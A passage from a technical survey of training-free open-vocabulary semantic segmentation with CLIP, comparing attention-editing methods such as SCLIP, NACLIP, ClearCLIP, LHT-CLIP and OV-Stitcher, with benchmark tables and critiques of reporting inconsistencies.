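Descriptions of MaskCLIP differ on what else remains of the last layer. Zhou and colleagues add the layer's input back to its output when they use a vision transformer. Bousselham, Petersen and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Everything*, say that MaskCLIP drops the last MLP. *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026) describes it as keeping only the value path. Two implementations called MaskCLIP may therefore give different results, especially since adding the input back does so much harm.

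### Self-self attention in CLIP Surgery, GEM and SCLIP

CLIP Surgery, the method in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* by Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), lets patches share information again, but chooses the partners differently. It compares values with values:

A(i, j) = softmax over j of s · v(i) · v(j)

where s is a scaling factor. Queries and keys come from two different matrices, so a high score between them doesn't mean that two patches show similar things. Vectors from the same matrix are similar when their patches are similar, so each patch attends mostly to itself and to others like it. This is self-self attention.

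This averaging can correct isolated errors. Suppose a patch on a dog's back scores 0.50 for "dog" and 0.52 for "cat", while similar patches nearby average 0.60 and 0.40. If the patch's own scores have a weight of 0.4 and the nearby average has a weight of 0.6, the patch's new scores are 0.56 for "dog" and 0.45 for "cat", so its label changes from "cat" to "dog".

Li and colleagues also use several late layers. They leave the original network running and add a parallel path that collects the value-value attention outputs of these layers. The path skips the MLPs because the outputs of some, especially the last one, were less similar to the correct text than wrong labels were.

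Some spots in the heatmaps light up whatever the text is, and CLIP produced much the same spots for an empty string. Li and colleagues therefore estimate what the heatmaps of all classes have in common and subtract it. Gandelsman's team subtracts an average heatmap for a similar reason. Both corrections help separate an object from its background, but they matter less for choosing between classes, because subtracting the same amount from every class doesn't change which class scores highest in a patch.

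Bousselham and colleagues then showed that the parallel path does not have to use values. Their method, GEM (Grounding Everything Module), uses the same kind of path with any of the three vectors. The table gives mIoU in per cent on PASCAL VOC and PASCAL Context. For the last two columns, they also scaled the vectors to length one and adjusted how sharply attention concentrates on the most similar patches.

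| Vectors compared | VOC | Context | VOC, normalised | Context, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries with keys (CLIP) | 10.4 | 7.7 | – | – |
| Values with values | 41.9 | 30.5 | 44.4 | 31.9 |
| Keys with keys | 43.9 | 31.0 | 44.8 | 32.0 |
| Queries with queries | 43.8 | 30.8 | 44.7 | 31.5 |
| All three combined | 43.1 | 30.7 | 45.1 | 32.3 |

All the self-self versions are within about three points of each other. The first row is unmodified CLIP, which also lacks the parallel path, so the jump of more than 30 points on VOC isn't due to the new attention alone.

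GEM can repeat the averaging, which pulls similar patches closer together until they form clusters. In a simulation with 20 random vectors, more repetitions produced fewer, larger clusters. Bousselham and colleagues suggest that this works because CLIP's projection matrices shrink the distances between tokens. That can't be the whole explanation, since GEM scales every vector to length one, which cancels any overall shrinking.

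Two small inconsistencies matter for reproducing GEM. The researchers say they fixed the number of repetitions at one, but their main VOC result of 46.2% matches the figure for two repetitions; the figure for one is 45.5%. The formula for combining the three outputs also divides their sum by two, whereas *VideoGEM* (2025), which extends the method to videos, describes an average. The factor affects the result because GEM adds the combined output to what it has collected from other layers.

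The same team also tested the methods on OpenImages V7, which has nearly 6,000 classes and marks individual points instead of outlines. They searched each image only for classes present in it. Unmodified CLIP scored 27.6%, MaskCLIP 42.0%, CLIP Surgery 47.8% and GEM 50.9%. GroupViT, a model trained to group the parts of an image, scored 36.5%, although it beats GEM on VOC. A model trained for segmentation on less varied data may recognise fewer unusual objects than CLIP does.

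SCLIP appeared in the same month as GEM and changes only the last layer. It adds two attention matrices:

A(i, j) = softmax over j of q(i) · q(j) / √d + softmax over j of k(i) · k(j) / √d

Wang and colleagues report that this raises CLIP's average over eight benchmarks from 14.1% to 38.2%. They also got competitive results when they replaced CLIP's query and key matrices with several random ones. The matrix seems to only measure how similar two tokens are, so the method doesn't depend on the specific weights CLIP learned for its queries or keys.

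### NACLIP favours neighbouring patches

Hajimiri and colleagues found that SCLIP's attention could still differ sharply between adjacent patches on the same object. A patch can also attend more to another patch than to itself. For example, if its key is (1, 0) and another patch has the much longer key (3, 1), its key's inner product is 1 with itself and 3 with the other key.

Their method, NACLIP (Neighbour-Aware CLIP), compares keys with keys and adds a bonus for nearby patches:

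A(i, j) = softmax over j of [k(i) · k(j) / √d + exp(−distance(i, j)² / 2σ²)]

The distance is measured in patches, and σ is 5. The bonus is 1 for the patch itself, 0.61 at a distance of 5, and close to 0 on the other side of a 14-by-14 window. Because the softmax takes exponentials, a bonus of 1 multiplies a patch's weight by about 2.7 before the softmax rescales the weights to add up to 1.

They also tried the bonus alone, without comparing any keys. The attention weights are then the same for every image, and each patch's output is a weighted average over a broad area around it. Even so, average mIoU rose from 13.6% to 25.9%, slightly higher than with key-key attention alone (25.4%). Using both together gave 27.9%. Much of the gain from changing CLIP's attention may therefore come from removing the original weights.

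### ClearCLIP removes the residual and the MLP

Lan and colleagues concluded that earlier work had concentrated too much on attention. ClearCLIP uses only the attention output of the last layer, with queries compared with queries:

new state of patch i = Σ over h and j of A(i, j, h) · W_VO(L, h) · z(j, L−1)

A(i, j, h) = softmax over j of q(i) · q(j) / √d

This omits the residual and the MLP. They justify dropping the MLP partly by citing Gandelsman and colleagues' finding that MLPs have little direct effect on the image embedding. That finding concerned the class token, so they also tested the removal on patch tokens. Dropping only the MLP lowered average mIoU from 27.3% to 25.9%, dropping only the residual raised it to 33.7%, and dropping both raised it to 37.5%. They suggest that removing the residual changes the MLP's input so much that its output becomes harmful.

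NACLIP removes the same two parts, so both papers can separate the effect of the new attention from that of the removal. Lan's team averaged over five benchmarks and Hajimiri's over eight. All figures are mIoU percentages for a ViT-B-16.

| Last layer | Lan and colleagues | Hajimiri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 12.6 | 13.6 |
| New attention only | 27.3 | 27.9 |
| Residual and MLP removed only | 27.6 | 29.7 |
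| Both | 37.5 | 39.4 |

The two teams used different attention formulas and partly different data, but in both sets of results each edit alone adds about 15 points and the two together add about 25. Removing parts of the layer helps at least as much as changing the attention, although most earlier papers focused on attention.

Some of SCLIP's gain probably comes from a larger attention output. Its two softmax terms each add up to 1, so the attention output is roughly twice as large as usual, while the residual stays the same. Lan and colleagues found that multiplying the attention output by a larger number improves segmentation with every type of attention.

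The residual matters even more in larger models. The next table shows Lan's averages over the same five benchmarks for two sizes of CLIP.

| Method | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 12.6 | 5.4 |
| MaskCLIP | 28.0 | 13.7 |
| SCLIP | 35.2 | 23.6 |
| ClearCLIP | 37.5 | 34.5 |

ViT-L is the better classifier and has smaller patches, but every method does worse with it. MaskCLIP's score falls by half, while ClearCLIP's falls by only three points. Lan and colleagues attribute this to the residual, which is much larger relative to the attention output in ViT-L. In that model, comparing queries with queries or keys with keys gave even worse results than CLIP's original attention until they removed the residual and the MLP.

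### The scores side by side

The table shows mIoU in per cent for a ViT-B-16 on five of the eight benchmarks, and the average over all eight. VOC has 20 types of object plus a background class, and Cityscapes has street scenes with 19 classes. All rows except the last come from Hajimiri and colleagues, who took most of the figures for other methods from earlier papers. The figures for ClearCLIP are from its own paper, except the average, which Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Looking Beyond the Window*.

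| Method | VOC | Context | COCO-Stuff | ADE20K | Cityscapes | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 18.6 | 11.2 | 5.7 | 3.2 | 6.7 | 13.6 |
| MaskCLIP | 43.4 | 26.4 | 16.7 | 11.9 | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| CLIP Surgery | 41.2 | 30.5 | 21.9 | 12.9 | 31.4 | – |
| GEM | 46.2 | 32.6 | – | 15.7 | – | – |
| SCLIP | 59.1 | 34.2 | 22.4 | 16.1 | 32.2 | 38.2 |
| NACLIP | 58.9 | 35.2 | 23.3 | 17.4 | 35.5 | 39.4 |
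| ClearCLIP | 51.8 | 35.9 | 23.9 | 16.7 | 30.0 | 38.1 |

Hajimiri and colleagues list CLIP Surgery's 30.5% under a version of Context that includes a background class. But the figure comes from Bousselham's team, who scored both CLIP Surgery and GEM on the 59 classes without background, so it belongs in the same column as GEM's.

MaskCLIP provides more than half of the total improvement, and the later methods have similar scores. Differences of a few points between them mean little, because the teams used different settings. MaskCLIP's score on VOC is 43.4% here, 38.8% in Lan's paper and 28.6% when Bousselham and colleagues ran it. VOC scores are especially sensitive to these settings because each method needs a rule for labeling patches as background. Bousselham's team used one fixed threshold, while *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* tries several and reports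 the best result.

SCLIP and NACLIP also describe some classes with several texts instead of one. When Lan and colleagues ran SCLIP without the extra texts and with larger images, its score on VOC fell from 59.1% to 51.4%, slightly below ClearCLIP's. On the seven benchmarks other than VOC with its background class, SCLIP averages 35.2%, ClearCLIP 36.1% and NACLIP 36.6%.

### How value vectors relate to patch contributions

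These edits seem to have little in common with the decomposition of the image embedding, which follows the class token and ignores the final states of the patches. But both approaches use the same terms from the last layer. This follows from the published formulas. Let

u(i, h) = P · W_VO(L, h) · z(i, L−1)

This is what head h can copy from patch i in the last layer, translated into the space that images share with text. Leaving aside normalisation and constant terms, the methods differ only in how they add up these vectors:

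| Quantity | Sum over the last layer |
|---|---|
| MaskCLIP's value vector for patch i | Σ over h of u(i, h) |
| Patch contribution of patch i | Σ over h of α(i, L, h) · u(i, h) |
| Self-self attention output for patch i | Σ over h and j of A(i, j, h) · u(j, h) |
| Attention output for the class token | Σ over h and j of α(j, L, h) · u(j, h) |

MaskCLIP weights every head equally, while the decomposition weights each head by the class token's attention to the patch and adds the corresponding terms from earlier layers. Self-self attention mixes in the vectors of similar patches. The first row describes only MaskCLIP's attention output, not versions that add the residual back.

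Zhou and colleagues came close to the decomposition two years before Gandelsman's paper. For the ResNet versions of CLIP, they wrote the image embedding as a weighted sum with one term per position, then dropped the weights. The weights can change a patch's label only if the layer has several heads, but their formula treats it as if it had one.

The last row of the table suggests why value vectors match text. CLIP's training compares captions with an embedding that contains a sum of the vectors u(i, h), so it shapes these vectors directly. The residual and MLP output of a patch in the last layer never pass through P during training. ClearCLIP removes these two parts and keeps a mixture of the vectors that training shaped directly. The decomposition thus helps explain why these edits work, although researchers developed most of them without it.

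To see the effect of the weights, suppose there are two patches and two heads, A and B. The text scores are the inner products of u(i, h) with the text vector for "dog".

| | Text score, head A | Text score, head B | Attention, head A | Attention, head B | MaskCLIP | Patch contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| Patch 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.22 |

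MaskCLIP adds each patch's two text scores, which gives both patches 0.6. The patch contributions are 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44 for patch 1 and 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.22 for patch 2. Their sum, 0.66, is what this layer's heads contribute to CLIP's score for "dog". MaskCLIP's numbers are not contributions to that score, because the class token never weights the patches equally.

The two approaches also normalise differently. Gandelsman and colleagues use the class token's mean and standard deviation for every term and score patches by inner products, so a patch with a longer vector can get a higher score. When a method reads out the patch tokens, the final layer normalisation uses each patch's own mean and standard deviation, and cosine similarity then ignores any remaining differences in length. The two patches' sums tie at 0.6 before these steps. Afterwards, their scores for "dog"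 could differ, but the difference would reflect the directions of their vectors, not how much they contribute to the embedding.

### When the attention weights help and when they hurt

The weights help separate one prominent object from its surroundings, which is the task in ImageNet-Segmentation. In the example, they break the tie in favour of patch 1.

With many classes, the attention weights can produce errors. Suppose patch 2 is at the edge of the dog and shows mostly grass. Its text scores for "grass" are 0.5 in head A and 0.2 in head B. MaskCLIP gives it 0.7 for "grass" and 0.6 for "dog", so it labels the patch correctly. With the attention weights, "grass" gets 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.18 and "dog" still gets 0.22, so the patch is wrongly labeled "dog". Head B has more influence here because the class token attends more to this patch in head B, but that attention doesn't measure how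 well each head describes the patch.

A background class makes this worse. Methods often label a patch as background when its scores for all classes are below a threshold. If the class token hardly attends to a patch of sky, the patch's contribution is small for every class, including "sky", so these methods label it as background.

The global patches that Shao and colleagues describe could distort the heatmap even when an image contains a single object. If the class token attends mainly to these few patches, which summarise the whole image, they should dominate the heatmap even if they lie outside the object. But patch contributions outlined objects quite well in Gandelsman's test. The models may differ in how strongly they rely on global patches, and summing over many heads and layers may dilute the effect. Hajimiri and colleagues tried using the class token to improve their own segmentation,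 but it made almost no difference.

On average, the weights seem to do little harm to segmentation. The last layer's contributions segmented almost as well as value vectors in the TraceCLIP experiments, and the ResNet model's head maps segmented better than MaskCLIP.

The full patch contribution also includes earlier layers, which may be a bigger disadvantage because their contributions segmented clearly worse than the last layer's in TraceCLIP. Earlier layers can still be useful, and *ResCLIP* (2024) uses attention from CLIP's intermediate layers to decide which patches should share information in the last layer.

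## Later training-free segmentation and what the benchmarks show

Edits to CLIP's last attention layer raised its average score on eight segmentation benchmarks from about 14% to 39%, but the best edits score within a point or two of each other. Researchers have since looked for further gains in CLIP's earlier layers and in the attention of other vision models. Most methods cut large images into windows, and researchers have also looked for gains at the borders between them.

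### Where CLIP stops separating objects

In *Improving Visual Discriminability of CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation*, Zhou, Jiang and Zhu (2025) present LHT-CLIP (short for layer, head and token), which changes CLIP before its last layer. They first measured two properties of the patch tokens in every layer except the last.

Visual discriminability is how well the tokens separate classes. The researchers measure it without text, using the cosine similarity of two patches' tokens to predict whether the patches show the same class. The score is the probability that a pair from the same class is more similar than a pair from different classes, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic alignment is how often a token matches the right class name after it passes through the last layer's value and output matrices.

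Discriminability rises through the early layers, then falls sharply over the two layers before the last in ViT-B-16 and the seven before the last in ViT-L-14. Alignment with text hardly improves over the same layers. When the tokens reach the last layer, where earlier methods begin their edits, their discriminability score on four datasets is 0.72 to 0.76 in ViT-B and 0.64 to 0.71 in ViT-L. This may be one reason ViT-L is worse at segmentation even though it is the better classifier.

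The researchers put part of the decline down to abnormal tokens, the same phenomenon as the "global" patches of Shao and colleagues. These tokens make the other patches more alike. An abnormal token has a few very large entries, which the Hoyer score detects:

Hoyer score = (√D − sum of absolute entries / length of the vector) / (√D − 1)

D is the number of entries. With four entries, (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0 and (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 1.

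### Three edits before the last layer

LHT-CLIP makes three changes:

1. In the layer before the last, it replaces every token whose Hoyer score is above a threshold with the average of its normal neighbours.
2. In the late layers where discriminability falls, it multiplies what the token already held by 1.1 and what the attention block and the MLP add by 0.9.
3. It averages the outputs of selected heads from earlier layers and measures how similar these averages are between patches. Each patch then takes a weighted average of the tokens of all patches whose similarity to it is at least 0.7.

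The table shows mIoU in per cent, averaged over COCO-Stuff, ADE20K and two versions of PASCAL Context. The starting point uses SCLIP's attention and omits the last layer's residual connection and MLP.

| Edit | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 25.0 |
| Replace abnormal tokens | 28.0 | 25.9 |
| Reweight the late layers | 28.1 | 26.8 |
| Average patches using selected heads | 28.4 | 28.5 |
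| All three | 29.2 | 30.1 |

The selected heads help most in both ViT-B and ViT-L. LHT-CLIP raises ClearCLIP's average across all eight benchmarks from 39.2% to 42.7% in ViT-B and from 34.9% to 42.7% in ViT-L, so the larger model no longer scores lower.

A cruder edit, which skips four late layers of ViT-L and feeds an earlier layer's output straight into the last one, achieves much of this. Combined with the first and third edits, it gave 40.8%. Three of the skipped layers are among the last four, which carry almost all of the direct effect on CLIP's image embedding. The layers that matter most for classifying an image therefore seem to contribute little to segmentation, at least when other edits compensate for their absence.

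### Choosing heads by pixel labels instead of text

To choose the heads, Zhou and colleagues apply their discriminability test to each head's output separately. They cite Gandelsman and colleagues for the idea of treating a layer's output as a sum over heads, but their criterion has little in common with TextSpan's labels:

| | TextSpan label | LHT-CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Output examined | What the head adds to the class token | What the head adds to the patch tokens |
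| Compared with | Text descriptions | Other patches |
| Data needed | Unlabelled images and a pool of sentences | Images with a class label for every pixel |
| Heads examined | Last four layers | All layers except the last |

A head that adds (1, 0) to every patch of a dog and (0, 1) to every patch of grass would get a perfect discriminability score even if neither vector resembled any text. A colour head could have a clear TextSpan label and still score badly, because its output is the same for a brown dog and a brown sofa. The third edit needs only the first kind of head, because it uses the heads to group patches and the last layer to name the groups.

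The two criteria also select from different parts of the network. Counting layers from zero, the ten heads for ViT-B are in layers 3 to 8, and only three of them are in the last four layers. The 30 heads for ViT-L are in layers 1 to 15, so none is among the 64 that TextSpan describes. (The paper numbers heads from one. Its main example of a highly discriminative head, head 11 of layer 6, is missing from its own top ten, so anyone reusing the list should check the numbering.)

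The evidence that these particular heads matter is weak. In ViT-B, all the heads of one well-chosen layer give 28.0%, 0.4 points less than the ten selected heads. In ViT-L, the single best head gives 27.5%, 30 heads give 28.5%, and 100 heads (more than a quarter of the candidates) give 28.4%. A comparison with random heads from the same layers would show how much the selection contributes, but the researchers didn't run one.

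LHT-CLIP trains no weights, but the researchers used 1,000 labelled training images from Context, ADE20K and COCO-Stuff to rank the heads and tune the settings. The same ranking and settings also improved results on VOC and Cityscapes, so they aren't specific to the first three datasets.

### GCLIP keeps the global tokens

Wang, Yan and Kang (2025) treat the same tokens as useful in *Rethinking the Global Knowledge of CLIP in Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation*. They argue that self-self attention makes each patch attend mainly to itself and similar patches, which loses context that could distinguish a cow from a horse.

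Their method, GCLIP, finds the first layer in which some token receives substantial attention from every patch. In ViT-B-16 this is layer 6, counting from zero. It then averages three attention matrices:

new attention = (attention of layer 6 + attention of layer 7 + query-query attention of the last layer) / 3

GCLIP also corrects the MLPs. In the later layers, a few output channels have far larger weights than the rest, which gives every patch the same large entries and makes the patches' value vectors similar. GCLIP shrinks any channel whose weight vector is more than 1.5 times as long as the average.

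On five benchmarks without a background class, ClearCLIP averages 37.5%. Shrinking the channels raises the average to 38.0%, and adding the attention from the middle layers raises it to 39.0%. LHT-CLIP's version of ClearCLIP averages 41.5% on the same benchmarks, although its baseline is about a point higher.

The two papers disagree about what the global tokens contain. Zhou and colleagues found a cosine similarity above 0.98 between abnormal tokens from different images, and concluded that they act mainly as a constant offset. The GCLIP researchers classified VOC images from the global tokens, and the predictions matched the class token's 75.0% of the time, compared with 44.3% for a random other token. Both findings can be true, because a few huge shared entries can dominate the cosine similarity while the smaller entries still differ.

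It's less clear that global tokens explain GCLIP's gain. On ADE20K, using the attention of layers 6 and 7 gave 18.1%, but layers 8 and 9 gave 18.0%, and even layers 4 and 5 gave 17.5%. Attention from the middle layers may help simply because patches of the same object are still easy to tell from other patches in those layers, as LHT-CLIP's measurements suggest.

One of GCLIP's control experiments is also relevant to patch contributions, which weight each patch by the class token's attention. Replacing the patches' attention from the middle layers with the class token's attention lowered the score from 33.7% to 27.0% on Cityscapes and from 18.5% to 16.6% on ADE20K. The class token's attention seems to be a poor guide to which patches should share information.

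### FSA feeds the predictions back

In most of these methods, the text plays no part in deciding which patches share information. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) change this in *Plug-in Feedback Self-adaptive Attention in CLIP for Training-free Open-Vocabulary Segmentation*. Their method, FSA, computes class scores for every patch, then uses these scores to correct the attention that produced them:

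1. Calculate each patch's class scores with the original attention, and again with attention spread evenly over all patches. Subtract the second set from the first to isolate the effect of the attention, and turn the result into probabilities.
2. Compare the probabilities of every two patches by their Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The similarity is 1 / (1 + divergence).
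3. Keep only the most similar patches for each patch, strengthen the highest similarities, and turn them into a new attention matrix F.
4. Combine F with the original attention A and apply the result to the value vectors V:

new output = (F·A + A·F + F) / 3 · V

For example, suppose three patches have probabilities for "dog" and "grass" of (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9). The first patch has a similarity of 0.96 to the second and 0.36 to the third, so it takes more information from the second.

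With ViT-B-16, FSA raises the average over eight benchmarks from 27.9% to 35.8% for MaskCLIP, from 38.2% to 40.6% for SCLIP and from 38.1% to 38.8% for ClearCLIP. It adds about a millisecond per image. The gains are largest where the original attention is worst. With ViT-L, for example, MaskCLIP rises from 13.9% to 32.6%. Feedback can't correct an error that all the similar patches share, and repeating it brought no further improvement.

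Chi and colleagues report gains on every dataset, but in their table ClearCLIP falls from 35.9% to 33.8% on Context without the background class and rises from 32.6% to 36.6% with it. The two new figures were probably swapped, since every other ViT-B method in the table scores higher without the background class. A swap would not explain ClearCLIP's drop on Cityscapes with ViT-L, from 27.9% to 27.2%.

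### Borrowing attention from another model

ProxyCLIP (2024) takes the attention from a different network. It runs the image through DINO as well as CLIP, and DINO's features decide which patches share information:

A(i, j) = softmax over j of γ · [s(i, j) − β · average of s]

Here s(i, j) is the similarity of DINO's features at patches i and j, and β and γ are fixed numbers. The method leaves out every pair for which the bracket is negative, then applies A to the value vectors of CLIP's last layer. It uses DINO to determine the regions because DINO separates objects well, and CLIP to label them because DINO has no text encoder.

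ProxyCLIP averages 42.3% when it pairs CLIP's ViT-B-16 with DINO. The score depends a good deal on the second model, and Chi and colleagues report 41.1% with DINOv2, 40.8% with SAM (Meta's Segment Anything Model, which outlines objects without naming them) and 36.7% with MAE, a model trained to fill in missing parts of images. FSA raises the DINO version's average to 43.3%.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) get their attention from Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator, in *Direct Segmentation without Logits Optimization for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation*. They start from CLIP's scores for one class at all patches and let them spread:

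f(l) = f(0) · T^l

Here f(0) contains the starting scores, T is a matrix made from Stable Diffusion's self-attention, and l is the number of steps. Each step passes part of a patch's score to the patches it attends to, until the scores are the same everywhere. The method records how many steps each patch needs before its score stops changing by more than a threshold. It repeats this for every class and assigns each patch the class whose score settles there in the fewest steps. A second version uses the work needed to move the scores to an even distribution (optimal transport) and does slightly worse.

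The published threshold of 0.3 can't apply to scores that add up to 1 over thousands of patches, because hardly any patch's score would change that much. The implementation presumably rescales the scores.

This method averages 46.9% with ViT-B and 47.8% with ViT-L. The researchers present it as an alternative to modifying attention, but their results suggest that attention still accounts for most of the gain. On four benchmarks, comparing CLIP's scores with an even distribution gives 19.6% before Stable Diffusion's attention is added and 40.8% after. Their variant that compares keys with keys, as NACLIP does, also gets 40.8%. With ordinary attention, they get 36.2%.

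### Errors at window borders

OpenAI trained the CLIP models in these tests mostly on 224-pixel images, so most methods cut a larger image into overlapping windows and average the scores where they overlap. A patch can exchange information only with other patches in its window. A method may therefore label the middle of a road as "road" in one window and "sidewalk" in the next, leaving a visible grid in the result.

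GLA-CLIP, by Lee and colleagues, lets each patch attend to patches in all windows. Patches still attend more to their own window, so the method replaces each patch's query with the average of the most similar patches in the whole image, and repeats this once. It also makes attention more selective for patches with few similar patches, so that thousands of unrelated patches don't outweigh the few that show, for example, a distant pedestrian.

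GLA-CLIP raises SCLIP's average from 38.2% to 39.8%, ClearCLIP's from 38.1% to 39.3% and ProxyCLIP's from 42.3% to 42.9%. With smaller windows, ProxyCLIP and GLA-CLIP together reach 44.0%. This falls to 43.0% without access to other windows but with the other two changes kept, so sharing across windows adds about one point.

OV-Stitcher (Moon, Oh and Ro, 2026) joins the windows earlier. It merges the queries, keys and values from DINO's last layer into one grid for the whole image and computes attention once. The rest follows CorrCLIP, an earlier method that uses masks from SAM 2 to stop patches from attending across object boundaries. After labelling the patches, it gives each SAM 2 mask the most common label inside it. OV-Stitcher also uses the language model LLaMA 3 to write 15 descriptions per class, such as "a large asphalt road without pedestrians".

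OV-Stitcher averages 50.7% with ViT-B, compared with 48.7% for CorrCLIP. On the six benchmarks for which Moon and colleagues list separate results, joining the windows adds 1.3 points, the new descriptions add 0.9, and both together add 2.2. Joining the windows in ProxyCLIP adds about one point, about the same as in GLA-CLIP.

### The eight benchmarks

The usual eight benchmarks come from five collections of photographs. The image counts are for the validation sets, on which researchers report their scores.

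| Benchmark | Classes | Images | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC20, VOC21 | 20, without and with background | 1,449 | Common objects |
| Context59, Context60 | 59, without and with background | 5,105 | Objects and surroundings |
| COCO-Object | 80 and background | 5,000 | Everyday objects |
| COCO-Stuff | 171 | 5,000 | Objects and surroundings |
| ADE20K | 150 | 2,000 | Indoor and outdoor scenes |
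| Cityscapes | 19 | 500 | Streets |

The average weights all eight benchmarks equally, so VOC, Context and COCO each count twice. Scores can also differ much more on VOC20 than on ADE20K, where even OV-Stitcher scores only 24.7%. A method can therefore raise its average by a point by improving mainly on pictures with one or two common objects.

### Current averages

The table lists the average mIoU, in per cent, of methods using OpenAI's CLIP over all eight benchmarks. The last column gives the length of the image's shorter side, the width of the window and the step between windows, in pixels. Several methods enlarge Cityscapes images further. GCLIP is missing because its average covers only five benchmarks.

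| Method | Other models | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | Image / window / step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CLIP only** | | | | |
| NACLIP | None | 39.4 | 36.5 | 336 / 224 / 112 |
| SCLIP with GLA-CLIP | None | 39.8 | – | 336 / 224 / 112 |
| SCLIP with FSA | None | 40.6 | 35.0 | 336 / 224 / 112 |
| ResCLIP with LHT-CLIP | None | 42.8 | 42.9 | 336 / 224 / 112 |
| SC-CLIP | None | 43.9 | 45.2 | – |
| **With a second model** | | | | |
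| ProxyCLIP | DINO | 42.3 | 42.9 | 336 / 336 / 112 |
| ProxyCLIP with FSA | DINO | 43.3 | 43.6 | 336 / 336 / 112 |
| ProxyCLIP with GLA-CLIP | DINO | 44.0 | – | 336 / 224 / 112 |
| Li and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 2 | 46.9 | 47.8 | Whole image |
| CorrCLIP | DINO, SAM 2 | 48.7 | 50.6 | – |
| OV-Stitcher | DINO, SAM 2, LLaMA 3 | 50.7 | 51.6 | 448 / 336 / 112 |

The LHT-CLIP paper describes its results as state of the art, but its comparison leaves out SC-CLIP, a 2024 method that scores higher with both models. SC-CLIP also beats ProxyCLIP, which uses a second model, so adding one isn't always an advantage. The highest scores come from methods that use SAM 2, whose masks supply the object boundaries that CLIP's coarse grid of patches lacks.

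Small differences in the table mean little. Lee and colleagues ran ProxyCLIP on VOC21 several times and changed one setting at a time:

| Setting changed | mIoU |
|---|---|
| None | 63.3 |
| Window of 280 pixels instead of 224 | 64.4 |
| Image of 448 pixels instead of 336 | 61.8 |
| Background threshold of 0.2 instead of 0.1 | 61.0 |
| One name per class instead of several | 60.4 |
| Step of 224 pixels instead of 112 | 59.7 |

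The results vary by 4.7 points with no change to the method, more than FSA or GLA-CLIP adds to ProxyCLIP. Comparisons within one paper are therefore more reliable than those between papers, if the researchers re-ran the older methods. Copied figures can also be wrong. In the LHT-CLIP paper, seven of the eight ViT-B scores for CLIP Surgery are identical to those for GroupViT, a different model.

### Why ImageNet-Segmentation scores aren't comparable

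Patch contributions score 54.5% on ImageNet-Segmentation, more than OV-Stitcher's average on the eight benchmarks. This doesn't mean that they segment images better.

The main reason is the number of classes. ImageNet-Segmentation has two, the named object and the background. If the object covers 40% of the pixels, a method that marks everything as background gets an IoU of 60% for the background and 0% for the object, which averages 30%. If walls cover 15% of the pixels on a benchmark with 150 classes, a method that labels everything "wall" gets 15% for that class and 0% for the other 149, which averages 0.1%.

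The list of classes also affects the result. On ADE20K, a method can mislabel a patch of a sofa as "armchair" or "cushion", but ImageNet-Segmentation has no competing class names. Adding synonyms for a class also changes the result, as the ProxyCLIP results show.

The procedures also differ. The patch-contribution test gives the model a single view of each image, whereas the multi-class tests usually combine results from many windows. Some methods then clean up the segmentation. OV-Stitcher, for example, takes a vote within each SAM 2 mask, which adds 1.8 points to its average score. Gandelsman and colleagues used OpenCLIP models, while most of the methods above use OpenAI's CLIP models.

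### A test that would settle the comparison

None of the segmentation studies discussed here tests the full patch contributions, summed over all layers, on the eight benchmarks. TraceCLIP comes closest, but it tested each layer separately, on five datasets. Helbling and colleagues tested the usual patch contributions with several classes, but only on VOC.

A fair test would use one CLIP model, such as OpenAI's ViT-B-16, with the same images, windows and class names throughout and no post-processing. It would compare four vectors for each patch:

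- the value vector from the last layer, as in MaskCLIP
- the last layer's contribution
- the contributions of the last four layers added together
- the contributions of all layers added together

Comparing the first two vectors would isolate the effect of the class token's attention weights, and the others would show whether earlier layers help or hurt. The comparison should test each vector with and without the same averaging over similar patches, because this averaging accounts for much of the difference between MaskCLIP and later methods. If contributions with averaging scored as well as ClearCLIP, the attention weights would not be hurting segmentation. If they scored lower, the weights would be discarding information that segmentation needs.

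The class token's attention adds up to 1 in every window, so a window that shows only sky gives its patches as much total weight as a window that contains the whole dog. Contributions from different windows therefore aren't on the same scale, and the test would have to address this. Running it once on whole images would show whether the difference in scale matters.

The same vectors should also be tested on ImageNet-Segmentation, with the same rule for choosing the threshold. If patch contributions came out ahead there but behind on the eight benchmarks, that would support the view that the attention weights help find the main object but don't help name everything around it. A third version of the test could give each method only the classes present in the image, which would separate naming errors from outlining errors.

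### What trained segmenters leave for these methods

Someone who only wants accurate masks of ordinary objects would now probably use a model trained for the task. Meta's SAM 3, released in November 2025, takes a short phrase and outlines every matching object in an image or video. Meta trained it on images with outlines for millions of different phrases. OV-Stitcher combines CLIP, DINO, SAM 2 and a language model to do something similar, but its main comparison doesn't include SAM 3. OV-Stitcher scores 24.7% on ADE20K and 31.8% on COCO-Stuff, well below the score of about 40% that models trained on outlined images reach.

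Meta trained SAM 2 on outlined objects, so a method that uses it depends on a trained segmenter, and "training-free" describes only the last step. Anyone with the hardware for OV-Stitcher could probably run SAM 3 instead.

The argument for training-free methods is stronger for unusual images, for which few labelled outlines exist. Lee and colleagues compared GLA-CLIP, applied to ProxyCLIP, with CLIP-DINOiser, which adds a small trained component to CLIP. GLA-CLIP averages 41.9% on the eight usual benchmarks and CLIP-DINOiser 40.3%, but on three sets of aerial photographs the gap widens to 39.6% against 29.9%. Even ClearCLIP, which uses no second model, reaches 34.3% on the aerial images. CLIP-DINOiser's training is much lighter than SAM 3's, however, so this result doesn't show how SAM 3 would do.

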